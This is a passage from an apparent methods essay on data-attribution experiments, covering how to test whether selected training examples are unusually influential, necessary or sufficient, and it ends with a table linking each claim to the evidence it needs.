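| 506 areas of Boston | 6 | −0.108 to −0.035 | Yes ($p=0.001$) |
| 1,295 sparrows | 1 | 0.011 to 0.219 | Yes ($p<0.001$) |

The law-student results show that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the removed examples were unusually influential. Removing 77 students reversed the sign of the estimate, but removing the most influential set of that size could be expected to do so. Removing 17 students changed the estimate much less, but still more than expected for a set that small.

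The sparrow is a more convincing case of a special example. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered two of its measurements in the wrong order, because swapping them would make the bird look ordinary. They recommend investigating excessive sets rather than deleting them automatically, since they may also reflect real differences that the model leaves out.

The theory covers only linear regression and assumes that the features are independent of the errors. For a neural network, an experimenter could split a large corpus into parts, train and score a model on each part, and compare the effects of removing the highest-scoring set from each. This would take far more compute than an ordinary random control. Without a comparison of this kind, a removal experiment can show that a set is more influential than average, but not that its influence is surprising for a top-scoring set.

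Examples can also be special because they share a property that causes their effect. Looking for that property only among the selected examples is risky, because what they share may only reflect how we selected them. For example, the ten largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution typically all exceed about 2.3. A better test is to find new examples with the property, without using influence scores, and check whether they have the same effect.

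### When a set does no better than random

A selection advantage of zero means that the selected examples had the same effect as average ones, and that effect may be large. In the risky-finance test, for example, the average effect was a drop of almost 5 points.

The model with interchangeable groups is an extreme case because every example has the same score. The top $k$ are therefore a random draw, and their expected advantage over a size-matched random control is zero. Yet each group is essential to the trained model's performance. With ten groups of 100 examples, the top ten examples cover 6.5 groups on average, while a method that takes into account what it has already chosen covers all ten. In one of Bai and Zhi's experiments with ten groups, ten examples chosen by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups and ten chosen adaptively covered 9.7. Examples can therefore differ greatly in what they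 add to a set, even if a ranking can't separate them.

The result also depends on the choice of intervention. One of the examples that Luo and colleagues predicted to promote abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the response declines to give one. This example could well teach a model to decline such questions, but deleting it would make little difference if many other examples teach the same thing. A null result from deletion therefore does not rule out that the example taught the behaviour.

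Changing training examples can also flip a prediction when removing the same number would not. Ilyas and colleagues found that, for half of the test images, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction, while removal took far more images. Mislabelling an image takes away evidence for the right answer, as removal does, but also adds evidence for the wrong one.

A null result may also be too imprecise to support any conclusion. If the measured advantage is 1 point with a standard error of 2, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 5 points. The experimenter should decide in advance how large an advantage would matter, and claim that the selected set is no more important than average only if the data rule out an advantage that large. Claiming that the set had no effect at all would also require a comparison with the unmodified model, after accounting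 for the change in the number of training steps.

### What each claim needs

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that researchers often treat as one: which data contributed to a behaviour, what might explain the contribution, whether the explanation predicts new results, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shapes the model's internal computation. They argue that evidence that answers one question doesn't settle the others.

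Texts that helped a model learn a skill may be of little use after the model has learned it. Other texts may become useful only once the model has the skills they build on. A high influence score is therefore evidence of how a text affected past training, and a developer who wants to choose future training data has to test that choice separately.

Matlin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *IF-GUIDE*. *IF-GUIDE* used a small model to select toxic tokens, and the selection also worked for larger models, but all the models trained on the same collection of web text. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method found a general property of harmful text that would help developers filter a different collection.

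The table combines these distinctions with the cases above.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The set mattered more than average | A larger effect than the same intervention on random sets, beyond the variation between draws and seeds | Whether its members are unusual and whether each one mattered |
| The set was necessary | The behaviour is absent after removal, even at the end of training | Whether the set is sufficient and whether a smaller set is also necessary |
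| The set was sufficient | The behaviour appears after training on the set alone, or after adding it to data that doesn't produce the behaviour | Whether a random set would also have been sufficient |
| The set only changed the speed of learning | Both learning curves level off at the same height, but at different times | Whether other behaviours have different end points |
| Every member mattered | Removal of single members in different combinations, with enough runs to detect small effects | Whether the members would matter in a different dataset |
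| The set is unusually influential | A larger effect than the most influential sets in comparable data | Why it is unusual |
| A shared property explains the effect | New examples with the property have the effect, and similar examples without it do not | How the property changes the model's internal computation |
| The rest of the data doesn't matter | Adding the rest to the selected set leaves the behaviour unchanged | Whether the rest matters for other behaviours |
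| The set had no special role | A precise estimate that rules out any advantage large enough to matter | Whether it contributed as much as average examples do |
| More data like this will help | A new training run that does better than one using a simpler selection method with the same total compute | Whether the benefit carries over to other models and collections of text |
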